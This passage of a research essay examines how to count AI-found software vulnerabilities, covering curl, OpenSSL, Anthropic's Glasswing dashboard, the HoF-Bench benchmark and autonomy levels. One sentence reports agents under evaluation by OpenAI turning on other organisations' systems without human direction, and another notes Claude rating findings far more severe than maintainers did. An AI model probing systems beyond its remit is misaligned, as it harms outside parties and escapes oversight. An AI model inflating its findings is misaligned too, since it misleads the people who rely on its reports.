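The share of reports that involve AI can also differ from the share of confirmed vulnerabilities that do. In April he said that *almost* every report used AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that curl receives 100 reports, 95 of which involve AI, and confirms 15. If all five reports written without AI are among those confirmed, a third of the vulnerabilities (5 of 15) came from people working without it. If every report involves AI, as he said in October, then every confirmed one does too.

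The AI share for the October release could be 75 per cent if only AISLE's finds are counted, at least 83 per cent if Anthropic's are added, or perhaps 100 per cent if any use of AI counts.

### Linux and Firefox

Greg Kroah-Hartman, who has long maintained the stable releases of the Linux kernel, replied to Stenberg's posts about AISLE in August. He wrote that he was "seeing the same for Linux" and had no idea what AISLE was doing differently. Fort quotes the reply as a sign that the pattern may extend beyond curl.

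Kroah-Hartman is in a good position to know, and he has no obvious reason to flatter AISLE. But he made the remark in passing and gave no number of reports or accepted vulnerabilities. It is also unclear what "the same" refers to. He might have meant that AISLE was sending many good reports, or that it was finding flaws where other tools had found none. Neither would establish AI's share of the kernel's vulnerabilities.

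Mozilla credits Mythos Preview with finding 271 vulnerabilities fixed in a single Firefox release in spring 2026, about twelve times the 22 that Claude Opus 4.6 had found in two weeks of searching the browser. Mozilla knows its own code and decides what to fix, so its count deserves more weight than a vendor's. But it works with Anthropic on these searches, which gives it some interest in their success.

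The 271 do not give AI's share of the vulnerabilities fixed in the release without the total. The number also changes meaning as people repeat it. Stenberg's slides have only the words "Firefox fixed 271 vulnerabilities", so a listener could take 271 as the total for the release and could not tell that AI was involved.

The same slide lists other increases from that spring. Google fixed 127 flaws in its Chrome browser, up from 30, and Apple fixed at least 52, up from 20. Totals would rise like this if AI were finding many more vulnerabilities, but also if a company hired more testers or cleared a backlog. The slide does not list who or what found any of these flaws.

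### HAProxy, GnuTLS, wolfSSL and the poll

In April, Stenberg asked on the social network Mastodon whether other open-source projects were seeing the same trend as curl, and he listed 27 whose developers said yes. They include Linux, Firefox, the version-control program git, the programming language Python, the encryption libraries GnuTLS and wolfSSL, and HAProxy, which distributes web traffic between servers.

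The poll was, as Stenberg says, quick and unscientific. He asked his own followers, who had been reading about AI reports at curl for months. Projects with nothing to report had little reason to answer, and he does not mention any that disagreed. "This trend" meant more reports, of higher quality, with signs of AI, so a developer who had noticed only some of these changes could have said yes. Stenberg says the numbers vary between projects but does not give any.

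The list is still useful evidence that the change is widespread, because 27 projects with different maintainers and very different purposes are unlikely to have all imagined it. Stenberg is also on the security teams of a few other projects, and in July the flood of reports to those projects hardly slowed while curl's own inbox was closed.

OpenSSH, GnuPG and OpenBSD, which have a reputation for careful security work, are missing from the list, but that may be only because nobody from those projects saw the question. People did answer from two projects that do similar jobs, libssh (secure remote logins) and Sequoia PGP (encrypted email and files).

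AISLE also lists sixteen CVEs that it found in Wireshark, a program for inspecting network traffic, and eight across the databases MySQL, MariaDB and PostgreSQL. In the video library FFmpeg, it first announced six CVEs among 21 security issues, and later in August another six that it described as High or Critical. These counts show that AISLE has found vulnerabilities in projects other than curl and OpenSSL, but they do not measure what share of each project's bugs it found.

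### The claims side by side

Stenberg or AISLE made or publicized most of the claims below, so fewer people are behind them than the number of projects suggests. The statements about HAProxy, GnuTLS and wolfSSL all became public through Stenberg's poll, and Kroah-Hartman's remark spread through an AISLE advertisement.

AISLE sells the system whose results it reports, and on 10 November it announced that the AI company Cohere had acquired it. Stenberg sells support for curl and has asked companies that depend on it for more funding, so he has a reason to stress how heavy the workload is. He has much less reason to exaggerate AI's part in the finds, and he said so when Mythos did poorly on curl. He has a good working relationship with AISLE, which uses his praise in its marketing, and a tie to wolfSSL, which made it possible for him to work on curl full-time.

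"Count" in the table means that the speaker gave a number that others could in principle check. "Impression" means a judgement from experience.

| Project | Speaker and date | Claim | Count or impression | Speaker's interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| curl | Stenberg, 13 December 2025 | AI-powered tools discovered all three pending vulnerabilities | Count | Maintains curl and sells support for it |
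| OpenSSL | AISLE, 27 January 2026 | Its AI system found all twelve vulnerabilities in one release | Count | Sells the system |
| curl | Stenberg, April 2026 | Almost every report uses AI; 15 to 16 per cent are confirmed | Impression of AI use; count of confirmations | As above |
| HAProxy, GnuTLS, wolfSSL and 24 others | Developers answering Stenberg's poll, April 2026 | They see the same trend as curl | Impression | Maintain the projects and handle the reports |
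| Firefox | Mozilla, spring 2026 | Mythos Preview found 271 flaws fixed in one release | Count | Makes Firefox and works with Anthropic |
| curl | Stenberg, May 2026 | Mythos's first scan found one vulnerability | Count | As above |
| curl | AISLE, June 2026 | It found 6 of the 18 vulnerabilities in one release | Count | Sells the system |
| Linux | Kroah-Hartman, quoted by Fort, 2 September 2026 | He sees "the same" in Linux as Stenberg saw with AISLE | Impression | Maintains Linux; AISLE uses the quotation in marketing |
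| curl | Fort, 2 September 2026 | AISLE found six vulnerabilities after Mythos and Codex Security found none | Count | Works for AISLE |
| curl | AISLE, 14 October 2026 | It found 75 per cent of the vulnerabilities in one release | Count | Sells the system; Cohere acquired it weeks later |
| curl | Stenberg, 22 October 2026 | Every one of hundreds of recent reports involved AI | Impression | As above |

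## Who or what counts as the finder

Stenberg's remark about curl's reports covers any use of AI, while AISLE's figure of 75 per cent covers only flaws that its system found. Both can be accurate, because there is no agreed limit on how much of the work a person can do before the find counts as theirs rather than the AI's. Anyone who counts AI finds has to choose a limit, and that choice can greatly change the share credited to AI.

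### Six levels of autonomy

Lbath and colleagues grade AI systems from A0 to A5 by how much of the work is left to the human, a scale modelled on the levels engineers use for self-driving cars. They grade four tasks separately: discovering a flaw, proving that it is real, patching it and checking the patch. The table applies their levels to discovery, with invented examples.

| Level | What the AI system does | Example |
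|---|---|---|
| A0 | Nothing | A programmer notices the flaw while reading the code |
| A1 | Advises a human, who performs every action | A chatbot suggests looking at the certificate code, and the programmer finds the flaw there |
| A2 | Performs steps that a human specifies | A programmer tells a model to check every use of one function for a missing length check |
| A3 | Plans and runs the search, but needs a human to prepare the target or help when it gets stuck | A researcher sets up the program for an agent and restarts it after an error |
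| A4 | Searches a given target without human intervention | A company gives its agent a codebase and later collects the findings |
| A5 | Chooses its own targets and works on many of them over long periods | An agent decides which projects to search and recovers from its own failures |

Because the tasks have separate grades, a flaw stays at A0 for discovery when a chatbot only writes the report, even if it writes all of it.

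An agent's level does not drop if a human checks its results afterwards. This is sensible, since findings from any source need checking, but it means a company's staff can remove an agent's mistakes without affecting its level. In June 2025 the security company XBOW reported that bounty programmes had judged 72 per cent of its agent's 886 closed reports to be genuine. XBOW's staff had reviewed the reports before sending them, but Lbath and colleagues still count this as the first case of A4 in discovery. They note that without it the first case would date from August 2025.

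They found A5 only in events from July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was evaluating turned to other organisations' systems without human direction and found unknown vulnerabilities in them. AISLE says its staff choose the software and its system does the searching, which fits A4.

The scale rates what a system has shown it can do, but counting AI finds requires a level for each flaw. A researcher can use an agent capable of A4 just to ask what a function does. The two authors who checked the ratings worked from written definitions and published descriptions of whole systems, yet they agreed on the level in only 88 per cent of the cases they both rated. Someone who had only a credit line to judge a flaw by would do much worse.

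### One flaw under three rules

Suppose a researcher thinks a library's code for reading image files has had too little attention. She prepares a test version and asks an AI agent to look for memory errors. The agent stops because a file is missing, so she supplies it and restarts the search. An hour later the agent identifies a possible flaw and demonstrates a crash. She confirms the crash and has a chatbot write the report.

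This is an A3 discovery. Under a strict rule, which credits AI only from A4 upwards, the researcher is the finder. Under a middle rule, which starts at A3, the AI is the finder because it planned and ran the search. A loose rule also credits the AI, because it counts any use of AI, including help with the report. The strict rule seems harsh here, since the researcher only chose the target and supplied a missing file, though her choice of a neglected part of the code may have been the most valuable decision anyone made.

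Suppose a project discloses ten flaws, and we know exactly how each one was found. The last three columns show how many of them each rule credits to AI.

| Part that AI played | Flaws | Strict | Middle | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrote the report only (A0 for discovery) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Advised (A1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Performed specified steps (A2) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
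| Ran the search with human help (A3) | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Searched a given target alone (A4) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Chose the target itself (A5) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| AI share | 10 | 30% | 50% | 90% |

AI found 30, 50 or 90 per cent of these ten flaws, depending on the rule for who or what counts as the finder. None of these figures is correct unless the rule is stated with it.

Published studies differ in the same way. In 2024 Google used AI-written test programs to fuzz OpenSSL, which turned up a decades-old memory flaw. Mosk includes it among discoveries by AI systems. Lbath and colleagues use writing such test programs as an example of A2, because the model performs one step in a process that people designed. Under the middle rule, the flaw would therefore not count as an AI find. One could also argue that the fuzzer, a much older kind of tool, did the searching.

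### Credits that name people

Applying any of these rules to real flaws requires knowing how people found them, and public credits rarely include that. Mosk combined CVE records with vendors' advisories and other sources into a database of 41,299 credited finders, including 39,597 persons, 1,649 teams or organisations and 14 AI systems. The database counts each finder once, so one AI system could have found hundreds of flaws. The small number of AI systems probably reflects the custom of crediting people more than how often people use AI.

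OpenSSL, for example, credits AISLE's finds to named employees, so a count based on names alone would treat them as human finds. Lbath and colleagues use a broader rule, counting a CVE record as an AI find if its credit, or a list published by a lab or vendor, names an AI system "or its operator". That rule includes AISLE's finds but still covers fewer than 3 per cent of the records from 2026. It could also include a flaw that an AI company's employee found by reading the code.

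AISLE describes the finder in more than one way. In its press release, its chief scientist, Stanislav Fort, said that all twelve of the January vulnerabilities in OpenSSL "were discovered by AI and validated by our research team". In its technical announcement, AISLE thanked four researchers for "contributing to these discoveries". In April it wrote that its "autonomous AI system" had discovered five more, but it credited the discovery of one of them to Fort and his colleague Pavel Kohout, and the fix to the AI system. These descriptions are consistent if the employees ran the system and checked its results.

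Some credits also appear in one database but are missing from another. *Never Emitted* (2026) found 238 CVE records issued by GitHub that lack the credits shown in the linked advisories.

Asking reporters has not worked well either. In 2025 curl added a question to its submission form about whether the reporter had used AI. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026), an account of a talk by Stenberg, says that people answered honestly for three or four reports and then stopped admitting that they had used AI. The question covered both finding the problem and writing the report, so even an honest "yes" would not have shown which the AI had done.

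### Judging by the wording

Since reporters rarely name their tools, maintainers look for signs of AI in the text. Stenberg's slides for that talk, *Open Source Security in spite of AI* (2026), list excessive politeness, perfect English, capitalised titles, emoji, too many bullet points and great length. Although he had read the reports himself, he could only estimate that worthless AI reports made up 30 to 70 per cent of submissions, and he added that the exact rate was hard to assess.

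At best, such signs reveal who wrote the text. Stenberg himself wrote in his blog post *The I in LLM stands for intelligence* (2024) that some reporters use AI to translate or phrase what they want to say, and that people who have not mastered English can still find security problems. In the invented set of ten flaws, a maintainer who relied on wording would wrongly credit AI with the two that people found and chatbots wrote up.

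It is just as easy to mistake an AI's finding for a human's. If an agent finds a flaw and its user describes it in three plain sentences, the report shows no trace of AI. In October 2026 Stenberg wrote that a good report starts with a human briefly explaining the problem, before the full text. Reporters who follow that advice will make AI's part harder to see.

The detailed duplicate reports that curl receives are better evidence of how reporters searched for flaws, but they can only suggest that AI use was common among those reporters. They don't show who or what found a flaw that only one person reported.

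### HoF-Bench

Even if everyone agrees that AI found a flaw, it can still be unclear whether the credit belongs to the model or to the harness around it. AISLE favours the harness, and its researchers call vulnerability discovery "a systems problem, not a single model call". Their benchmark, *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, July 2026), tests how many of the company's past finds weaker models can find again. It uses 95 of the 287 CVEs then listed in AISLE's public "Hall of Fame".

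The 95 CVEs come from eight projects. Four are written in C: OpenSSL, curl, GnuTLS and the Apache web server. The others, pearweb, FOGProject, OpenEMR and WeKan, are written in PHP or JavaScript. For each CVE, the harness gives the model a vulnerable version of the code and the names of one to seven files to examine, but not the CVE identifier, the description or the fix.

The harness is deliberately simple. In half of the runs, a model first writes a short briefing on what the code does and how an outsider could reach it. The model under test then proposes up to five flaws. Three rounds of review follow, and a final arbiter decides which findings to keep.

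The researchers tested ten models, none of them a frontier model. Five were open-weight models, which anyone can download, and five were small commercial ones. Each model examined all 95 cases four times with the briefing and four times without it:

95 × 10 × 2 × 4 = 7,600 runs.

A larger model, GPT-5.6 terra, judged the findings. It had the correct answer for each case, but had no information about which model had produced a finding, whether that model had used a briefing, or which of the four passes the finding came from. It accepted a finding only if the code path, the cause, the conditions for an attack and the security impact all matched the CVE.

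The best model, GPT-5.6 luna, found 65 of the 95 in four passes, or 68 per cent. Six of the ten models found at least 50, and the weakest, Mistral Small 4, found 38. All ten together found 85. The results varied greatly by programming language. These are the figures for four passes with the briefing:

| Language | CVEs | Median model | Best model | Missed by every model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JavaScript | 24 | 81% | 100% | 0 |
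| PHP | 26 | 63% | 73% | 2 |
| C | 45 | 31% | 62% | 9 |

The overall score therefore overstates how well the models do on projects such as OpenSSL and curl, which are written in C. On C code, the typical model missed more than two thirds of the flaws. The researchers suggest that the evidence for a flaw in C often lies outside the files the model is examining.

Repeating the search helped much more than the briefing did. Four passes found 12 to 20 more CVEs per model than one pass. Mixing models worked even better. Twelve passes divided among three cheap models found 70 CVEs for $66, while four passes by GPT-5.6 luna found 65 for $128. The models succeeded in 54 per cent of model-CVE pairings with the briefing and 52 per cent without it, a difference that could be chance. The briefing also produced more findings for someone to check.

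### What the target files give away

Telling the model which files to examine removes a large part of the search. The designated files have a median of 911 lines per case, equivalent to about 0.5% of curl's roughly 176,000 lines of C. The files are also chosen because they contain a known vulnerability, whereas a real searcher has to examine many files that contain none.

This also affects how much checking is needed. The models produced three to four distinct findings for each CVE they rediscovered, but a scan of a whole project would also produce findings in all the other files, so the real number would probably be higher. The researchers acknowledge that the benchmark does not measure false positives or the ability to search a whole codebase.

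HoF-Bench shows that small models can recognise many of these flaws when someone tells them where to look. AISLE's system had to find the right place first. That may have been much of the original achievement, since 65 of the flaws could be found again without a frontier model or an elaborate harness, but the benchmark cannot test this.

AISLE has a commercial interest in the result, because it gains if customers believe they do not need the most expensive model. All the authors worked for AISLE or had ties to it. The company supplied the flaws, and its AI had already found all of them, so the set excludes any that its system missed. The CVEs were public, and some models may have seen them in training. The judge and the top-scoring model both came from OpenAI, and no human audited the judge's decisions. AISLE states these limits and has released the data so that others can check the scoring.

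### How much the harness adds

HoF-Bench used the same basic harness throughout, so the gap between 38 and 65 reflects differences between models. To measure what a harness adds, researchers have to keep the model the same and change the software or instructions around it.

Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026), in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, did part of this from outside AISLE. They searched for vulnerabilities that were not yet public in a program that routes requests to AI models. They gave the model either a short request to look for vulnerabilities or detailed instructions with a guide to severity, a list of vulnerability types and advice on avoiding false alarms. The rest of the harness stayed the same, including a simple pattern search that selected the files for the model to examine.

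The detailed instructions raised the average number of confirmed vulnerabilities from 30.5 to 71.5 for GLM-5.1, a mid-range open-weight model, and from 72.5 to 91.5 for Composer-2.5, a low-cost model. GPT-5.5, the strongest of the four models in this comparison, improved only from 80 to 86.5, so Composer-2.5 overtook it. A good harness can evidently make up for a weaker model, but it helps a strong model less.

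The size of these effects is uncertain. Each figure averages only two runs, and with the short request a model's total could change by a third from one run to the next. GLM-5.1's cost per run also rose from $13 to about $71 with the detailed instructions, so some of its gain may have come from searching longer. Its share of false or unresolved reports rose from 13 to 28 per cent. Comparisons between models are less reliable than comparisons within one model because the models ran in different agent software. For example, GPT-5.5 used OpenAI's Codex and Composer-2.5 used Cursor.

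A flaw counts as an AI find whether the model or the harness contributed more to finding it, so the distinction doesn't affect the first-finder share. It does matter when people use a company's list of CVEs as evidence of what a particular model can do. With a worse harness, the same model might have found half as many flaws, or nearly as many if it was already very strong.

### Who gains from the AI label

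A company that sells an AI security tool benefits when people credit the tool. The HoF-Bench paper says that AISLE's analyser "is credited with" more than 280 CVEs, although OpenSSL's credits name AISLE's employees. AI labs benefit similarly, because discoveries in famous software advertise their models. Neither has much reason to emphasize how much its staff contributed.

Bounty hunters at curl, by contrast, had an incentive to hide their use of AI. The project used to pay from $500 for a Low vulnerability to $10,000 for a Critical one, and for a time Stenberg tried banning reporters who used AI. Admitting to using it could therefore cost someone a reward, while a denial was almost impossible to disprove. The bans had little effect because a banned reporter could open a new account the next day.

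Curl ended its bounty, but people who report flaws still want recognition. As *Never Emitted* points out, public credit is the usual non-monetary reward for reporting a flaw, and for researchers without an employer it is often the only lasting record of their work. Those who hope this record will lead to a job have little reason to share the credit with a chatbot.

AI companies' announcements probably understate the human work behind their finds, while credits to individuals leave out a great deal of AI use. These biases are unlikely to cancel out, because individuals far outnumber AI companies among credited finders. The credit lines as a whole therefore probably understate how often AI took part. It is much harder to estimate how often AI did enough to count as the finder, because people who report bugs seldom give the necessary details.

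## What counts as a vulnerability

The email that delivered Anthropic's November 2026 scan to curl announced 45 security vulnerabilities, of which the maintainers accepted five. By 18 November none of the five was in the public CVE database, because curl publishes its CVE records only when it ships a release. The scan's total on that date was therefore 45, five or zero, depending on whether someone counted reported, accepted or published vulnerabilities. Anyone calculating AI's share of a project's vulnerabilities has to choose one of these stages and use it for both AI and human findings.

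### The 45 findings in curl

curl joined the service at the end of October, after one of its maintainers, Max Dymond, applied. Each finding came with its own report and a way to reproduce the problem, and many had a suggested patch. Anthropic's analysis rated one finding Medium and the other 44 Low. It also listed 23 problems that it considered ordinary bugs, which the maintainers had yet to examine when Stenberg wrote about the scan.

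The maintainers rated all five accepted vulnerabilities Low, including the one that Anthropic had rated Medium. Of the other 40 findings, 36 were ordinary bugs and four were neither bugs nor vulnerabilities.

The table compares this scan with other reports that curl received in 2026. The figures for August come from AISLE, which ran that scan.

| Reports to curl in 2026 | Findings | Vulnerabilities | Ordinary bugs | Neither |
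|---|---|---|---|---|
| All reports, earlier in the year | not given | 15–16% | about 43% | about 41% |
| Mythos Preview, May | 5 | 1 (20%) | 1 (20%) | 3 (60%) |
| AISLE, August | 29 | 6 (21%) | 22 (76%) | 1 (3%) |
| Anthropic's service, November | 45 | 5 (11%) | 36 (80%) | 4 (9%) |

Anthropic's service had the lowest confirmation rate of the four, but the problems it reported were real far more often than those from the average reporter. Stenberg concluded that its reports were of high quality but that it classified problems as vulnerabilities far too readily. He had written in October that AI tools were still bad at distinguishing bugs from vulnerabilities, and that human reporters were too.

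The difference between 11 per cent and the usual 15 or 16 per cent may mean very little. If the maintainers had accepted two more of the 36 ordinary bugs as vulnerabilities, the rate would have been 7 / 45, or 16 per cent. They had recently become stricter about what deserves a Low rating, so they might well have accepted two or more of the 36 in the spring.

### From candidates to CVE records

Anthropic also searches other open-source software, as part of Project Glasswing, the effort it launched with Mythos Preview in April 2026. The dashboard that Anthropic (2026) keeps for this work shows how quickly the numbers shrink. These are the totals for 2 November:

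| Stage | Number | Relative to candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates produced by Claude models | 37,966 | 100% |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 | 16.8% |
| Judged valid by those firms | 6,009 | 15.8% |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 | 13.4% |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 | 9.6% |
| Patched | 629 | 1.7% |
| CVE records issued | 230 | 0.6% |

Not every row is a subset of the one above, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers without an outside review. "Acknowledged" means only that a maintainer replied.

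Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability, before anyone has checked it. One mistake in a program can cause several different crashes, so there are probably many more candidates than separate mistakes, even if every candidate is real. Duplicates also remain in later stages. In November Anthropic lowered its total of reported findings, partly because many had turned out to duplicate its other findings.

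Such duplicates may appear in the results of Patch the Planet, a bug-finding initiative whose dashboard is published by the security firm Trail of Bits. The list for Scapy, a tool for handling network packets, has three entries about an incomplete TLS record header that stops a capture, one rated High and two rated Medium. Their titles suggest one problem reported three times, though they could be three separate bugs. The initiative's total also includes reports that reviewers later closed.

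Counting CVE records can overstate the total too. Anthropic's list has at least four findings with two CVE records each, including one in the operating system FreeBSD and one in wolfSSL. But counting only CVEs leaves out flaws that have just a GitHub Security Advisory, a notice that a project publishes on GitHub. Anthropic's findings had received 503 of these advisories by November, more than twice the number of CVEs, though some findings have both. Some maintainers fix flaws without publishing any notice.

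The outside firms judged 94 per cent of the findings they reviewed to be valid, compared with 11 per cent at curl, but the firms were mostly checking whether a problem was real, while the curl team also checked whether it was dangerous enough to count as a vulnerability. Anthropic's "true positive rate" includes real bugs that someone had already reported, and bugs that the maintainers are unlikely to fix because, for example, an attacker could not normally reach the code. The 45 curl findings might have scored as high as (5 + 36) / 45, or 91 per cent, by that standard.

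AI's share of raw candidates would be almost useless for comparing how many flaws AI and people find. A model's harness records every suspicion, but a person reading code drops most suspicions without writing them down. Nearly all recorded candidates would therefore come from AI, even in a project where people found most of the real flaws.

### Invalid findings and slow repairs

By mid-2026 Anthropic had reported more than 23,000 findings from Project Glasswing, but only 126, about one in 180, had led to published CVEs. These figures come from Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*.

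The rest were not necessarily false alarms. Finders usually keep a new flaw private for 90 days, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic*, and 30 June was only 84 days after the project's launch. Few of the findings had been checked by then. As of May, Anthropic and its partner firms had assessed 1,752 of 23,019, all from the 6,202 that Anthropic considered high- or critical-severity. They judged more than 90 per cent of those assessed to be real flaws.

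The later totals also point to delay. According to *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), Anthropic had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities by 22 May and knew of patches for 97, or 6 per cent. By 2 November the patched share had doubled to 12 per cent, although Anthropic had sent about 3,500 more reports.

Delay is only part of the explanation. The firms rejected 367 of the 6,376 findings they had reviewed by November, and nobody knows how many of the other 31,590 candidates are invalid. The firms' 94 per cent acceptance rate may not hold for those candidates, because Anthropic sends the most serious ones for review first.

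Garrity (2026) doubts Anthropic's rate of valid findings, then 91.4 per cent, because more findings had been withdrawn or marked as duplicates than fixed. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, he examined the ledger in which Anthropic records its findings, usually without details until the private period ends. Of its 2,736 entries, 202 were fixed and 247 were withdrawn or marked as duplicates.

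The numbers support this less than they appear to. Anthropic withdraws an entry if it was mistaken, but also if the flaw was already known or if someone edited the details and created a new entry. The number of fixed findings depends on how quickly maintainers work. Garrity's other criticisms are stronger. He found that the dashboard listed 421 patched findings when the ledger showed 202. He also found 18 flaws that somebody had patched before Anthropic reported them. These flaws were real, but Anthropic had waited too long to be credited with finding them first, so delays in reporting can permanently lower the share of flaws that AI is credited with finding first.

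According to Lbath and colleagues, XBOW had sent 1,060 reports to bounty programmes by June 2025. The programmes had accepted about 640 as genuine, but only 130 had been fixed, so roughly 500 genuine reports had not yet led to a recorded fix.

Lbath and colleagues collected similar fix rates for other programmes. Some count every fix up to a certain date, and others count only fixes made within 90 days of the report.

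| Programme | Period | Reported | Fixed | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz (automated fuzzing) | 2021, within 90 days | 23,907 | 16,952 | 71% |
| Project Zero (Google's human researchers) | 2019–21 | 376 | 351 | 93% |
| Big Sleep (Google's AI agent) | to October 2026 | 87 | 82 | 94% |
| FuzzingBrain (AI system) | to February 2026 | 62 | 36 | 58% |
| syzbot (automated fuzzing) | 2019–23, within 90 days | 8,387 | 2,168 | 26% |
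| Patch the Planet | to November 2026 | 2,118 | 506 | 24% |
| Anthropic, reviewed by a firm | to November 2026 | 1,871 | 464 | 25% |
| Anthropic, sent directly | to November 2026 | 3,216 | 165 | 5% |
| XBOW on HackerOne | to June 2025 | 1,060 | 130 | 12% |

Big Sleep's fix rate is almost the same as Project Zero's, so maintainers fix AI findings when they receive a modest number of carefully chosen ones. Syzbot's fix rate was already low before AI models sent any reports. The number of reports therefore seems to matter at least as much as whether an AI found the problem. However, Lbath and colleagues warn that the programmes also differ in their targets and in the validity, severity and age of their reports.

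The 5 per cent fix rate for Anthropic's direct reports is the hardest to interpret. These reports had no outside review, and Anthropic warns that they may contain false positives. They may also be more recent or less serious than the reviewed ones. Any of these would lower the fix rate.

Patch the Planet's own dashboard could easily mislead a reader. It showed 2,036 potential bugs at a time when its totals were slightly lower than those in the table, with 1,357 labelled "reported + confirmed". That looks like a confirmation rate of 67 per cent. But the dashboard also listed 213 bugs with a fix awaiting approval and 466 with a fix already merged, and

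1,357 + 213 + 466 = 2,036.

The three labels thus appear to divide up all the reports, including those that reviewers closed. Fixes accepted by the projects came to 466 of 2,036, or 23 per cent. The dashboard gives no separate count of confirmed bugs, which a confirmation rate would require.

Microsoft and GitHub tried sending far fewer reports. In a pilot described on 17 November in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026), they reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 private reports for six projects. If "thousands" means at least 2,000, that is fewer than one report for every twenty findings. A Microsoft model searched the code, GitHub's security team removed duplicates, and seven Microsoft researchers checked the rest by hand and worked out fixes. They spent about two days on each project, according to 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗*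 (2026).

By 15 November the maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 problems, a good rate for a short pilot, and had released 14 of the fixes to users. The reduction from thousands to 99 does not give the model's error rate, because the selection removed duplicates as well as false alarms. It also saved maintainers a lot of time. A maintainer of the image-processing program ImageMagick said that just reading and understanding a security report usually took 30 minutes to an hour.

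Fixes are not a perfect measure of real vulnerabilities either. SRLabs' *AI-generated code, AI-generated findings, and the verification bottleneck* recounts a discussion among developers of OpenSC, a library for smart cards. They considered replacing a text-copying function that tends to attract automated warnings and CVE reports. One participant took this as an attempt to reduce the number of reports, which the developers could want even if they did not believe the code was unsafe. SRLabs also cites a February 2026 check of three flaws that Anthropic had presented as examples of the more than 500 found by Claude Opus 4.6. None appeared to have a CVE, and the fixes for two had not yet appeared in a release. The maintainers may have considered the flaws unimportant or may not have finished the work.

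### Where projects draw the line

A project can decide that a real flaw is not a vulnerability. curl's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* defines Low severity as a security problem that is truly hard or unlikely to exploit or trigger. Flaws below that fall into an unofficial level and get no CVE. curl put the error with host names that begin with a dot in this level.

curl raised the line between these levels during 2026. In October, Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, wrote that the team had discussed dismissing every Low issue but could not. If curl refused a CVE for an actual vulnerability, the reporter could appeal and another issuer would assign one. The team can still reject problems that harm no real user. Besides unrealistic combinations of options, Stenberg's examples include faults that occur every time, so that a developer would notice them at once.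 By November the project had decided to put more such cases in the "ordinary bug" group.

Stenberg (2026), in *Scrutinize our assessments*, invites anyone with a convincing argument to object to a rating, including a rating of no vulnerability. Even so, curl's monthly totals for 2026 are not strictly comparable, because a flaw that counted as a vulnerability in March could have been classed as an ordinary bug in November.

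OpenSSL's count has a different gap, since it leaves out flaws fixed before the faulty code appeared in a release. According to *AISLE Discovered 12 out of 12 OpenSSL Vulnerabilities*, a summary of the company's announcement, AISLE found six such flaws, which never got a CVE. Leaving them out is reasonable from a user's point of view, because nobody was exposed to them, but they still took skill to find. Counting them would raise AISLE's total from 12 to 18, but its share would be unknown, because no public list shows how many unreleased flaws OpenSSL's programmers or others caught.

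The Linux kernel's threshold is much lower than curl's. When the kernel project began issuing CVE numbers in 2024, its developers wrote in their documentation that almost any kernel bug might be exploitable, so their CVE team would be overly cautious and assign a number to any bug fix it identified. If curl had followed that rule in November, most of the 36 ordinary bugs could have become CVEs, and the scan would have produced up to 41 CVEs instead of five.

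Different thresholds also make confirmation rates hard to compare between projects. Lbath and colleagues collected rates ranging from about 5 per cent of curl's reports in 2025 to 97 per cent at wolfSSL. The worthless AI reports curl received that year probably explain much of the difference. But a project that accepts minor problems as vulnerabilities will have a higher rate than a strict one, even if both receive equally good reports.

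A lower threshold increases the total, but it changes AI's share only if AI and people find different proportions of minor flaws. Suppose that an AI system reports 40 real flaws in an invented project, of which four are clearly dangerous and 36 are doubtful. People report ten, of which six are clearly dangerous and four are doubtful. A strict project counts only the dangerous ones, and AI's share is

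4 / (4 + 6) = 40 per cent.

A lenient project counts everything, and the share is

40 / (40 + 10) = 80 per cent.

In curl, AI tools probably find more doubtful flaws than people do. Stenberg writes that the tools tend to report problems no user has ever run into. A lower threshold would therefore probably favour AI there. In Linux the effect could be the opposite, because a rule that covers nearly all bug fixes also includes the many bugs that people find through ordinary use and would never have reported as security problems.

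### Counting only the severe flaws

Someone who cares mostly about dangerous flaws could keep the project's list and look only at the severe ones. Take an invented set of 20 vulnerabilities, all with known finders:

| Severity | Found by AI | Found by people or older tools | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1 | 3 | 25% |
| Medium | 3 | 2 | 60% |
| Low | 10 | 1 | 91% |
| All | 14 | 6 | 70% |

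AI found 70 per cent of the vulnerabilities if each one counts equally, but only 25 per cent of the High ones.

A weighted share is a compromise. If a High flaw counts for ten points, a Medium one for three and a Low one for one, AI has 10 + 9 + 10 = 29 points and the others have 30 + 6 + 1 = 37, so AI's share is 29 / 66, or 44 per cent. With weights of five, two and one, it would be 51 per cent. Nobody has a good way to choose the weights, so reporting the share for each severity level separately is usually clearer.

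The weakness of the High-only share is that it often depends on very few flaws. If AI had found one more High flaw in the invented set, its share of them would have risen from 25 to 40 per cent. In an extreme real case, OpenSSL's June 2026 release, OpenSSL credited Anthropic on eight of the eighteen vulnerabilities, or 44 per cent. Counting only High-severity ones would raise that to 100 per cent, because there was only one and Anthropic was credited on it.

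The result also depends on who assigns the ratings. Garrity compared the findings in Anthropic's ledger that both Claude and the maintainers had rated for severity. Claude rated 91.5 per cent of them high or critical, and the maintainers rated 51.3 per cent that way. He suspects that Claude was making a generic judgement without good instructions from an expert. The maintainers can be wrong, but they know more about how people use their software, and they have less reason than Anthropic to want impressive findings.

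Suppose the AI company in the invented set rates the three Medium flaws it found as High, while everyone else's flaws keep the maintainers' ratings. AI's share of the High flaws would then rise from one of four to four of seven, or 57 per cent. For a fair comparison, one party needs to rate all the flaws by the same standard.

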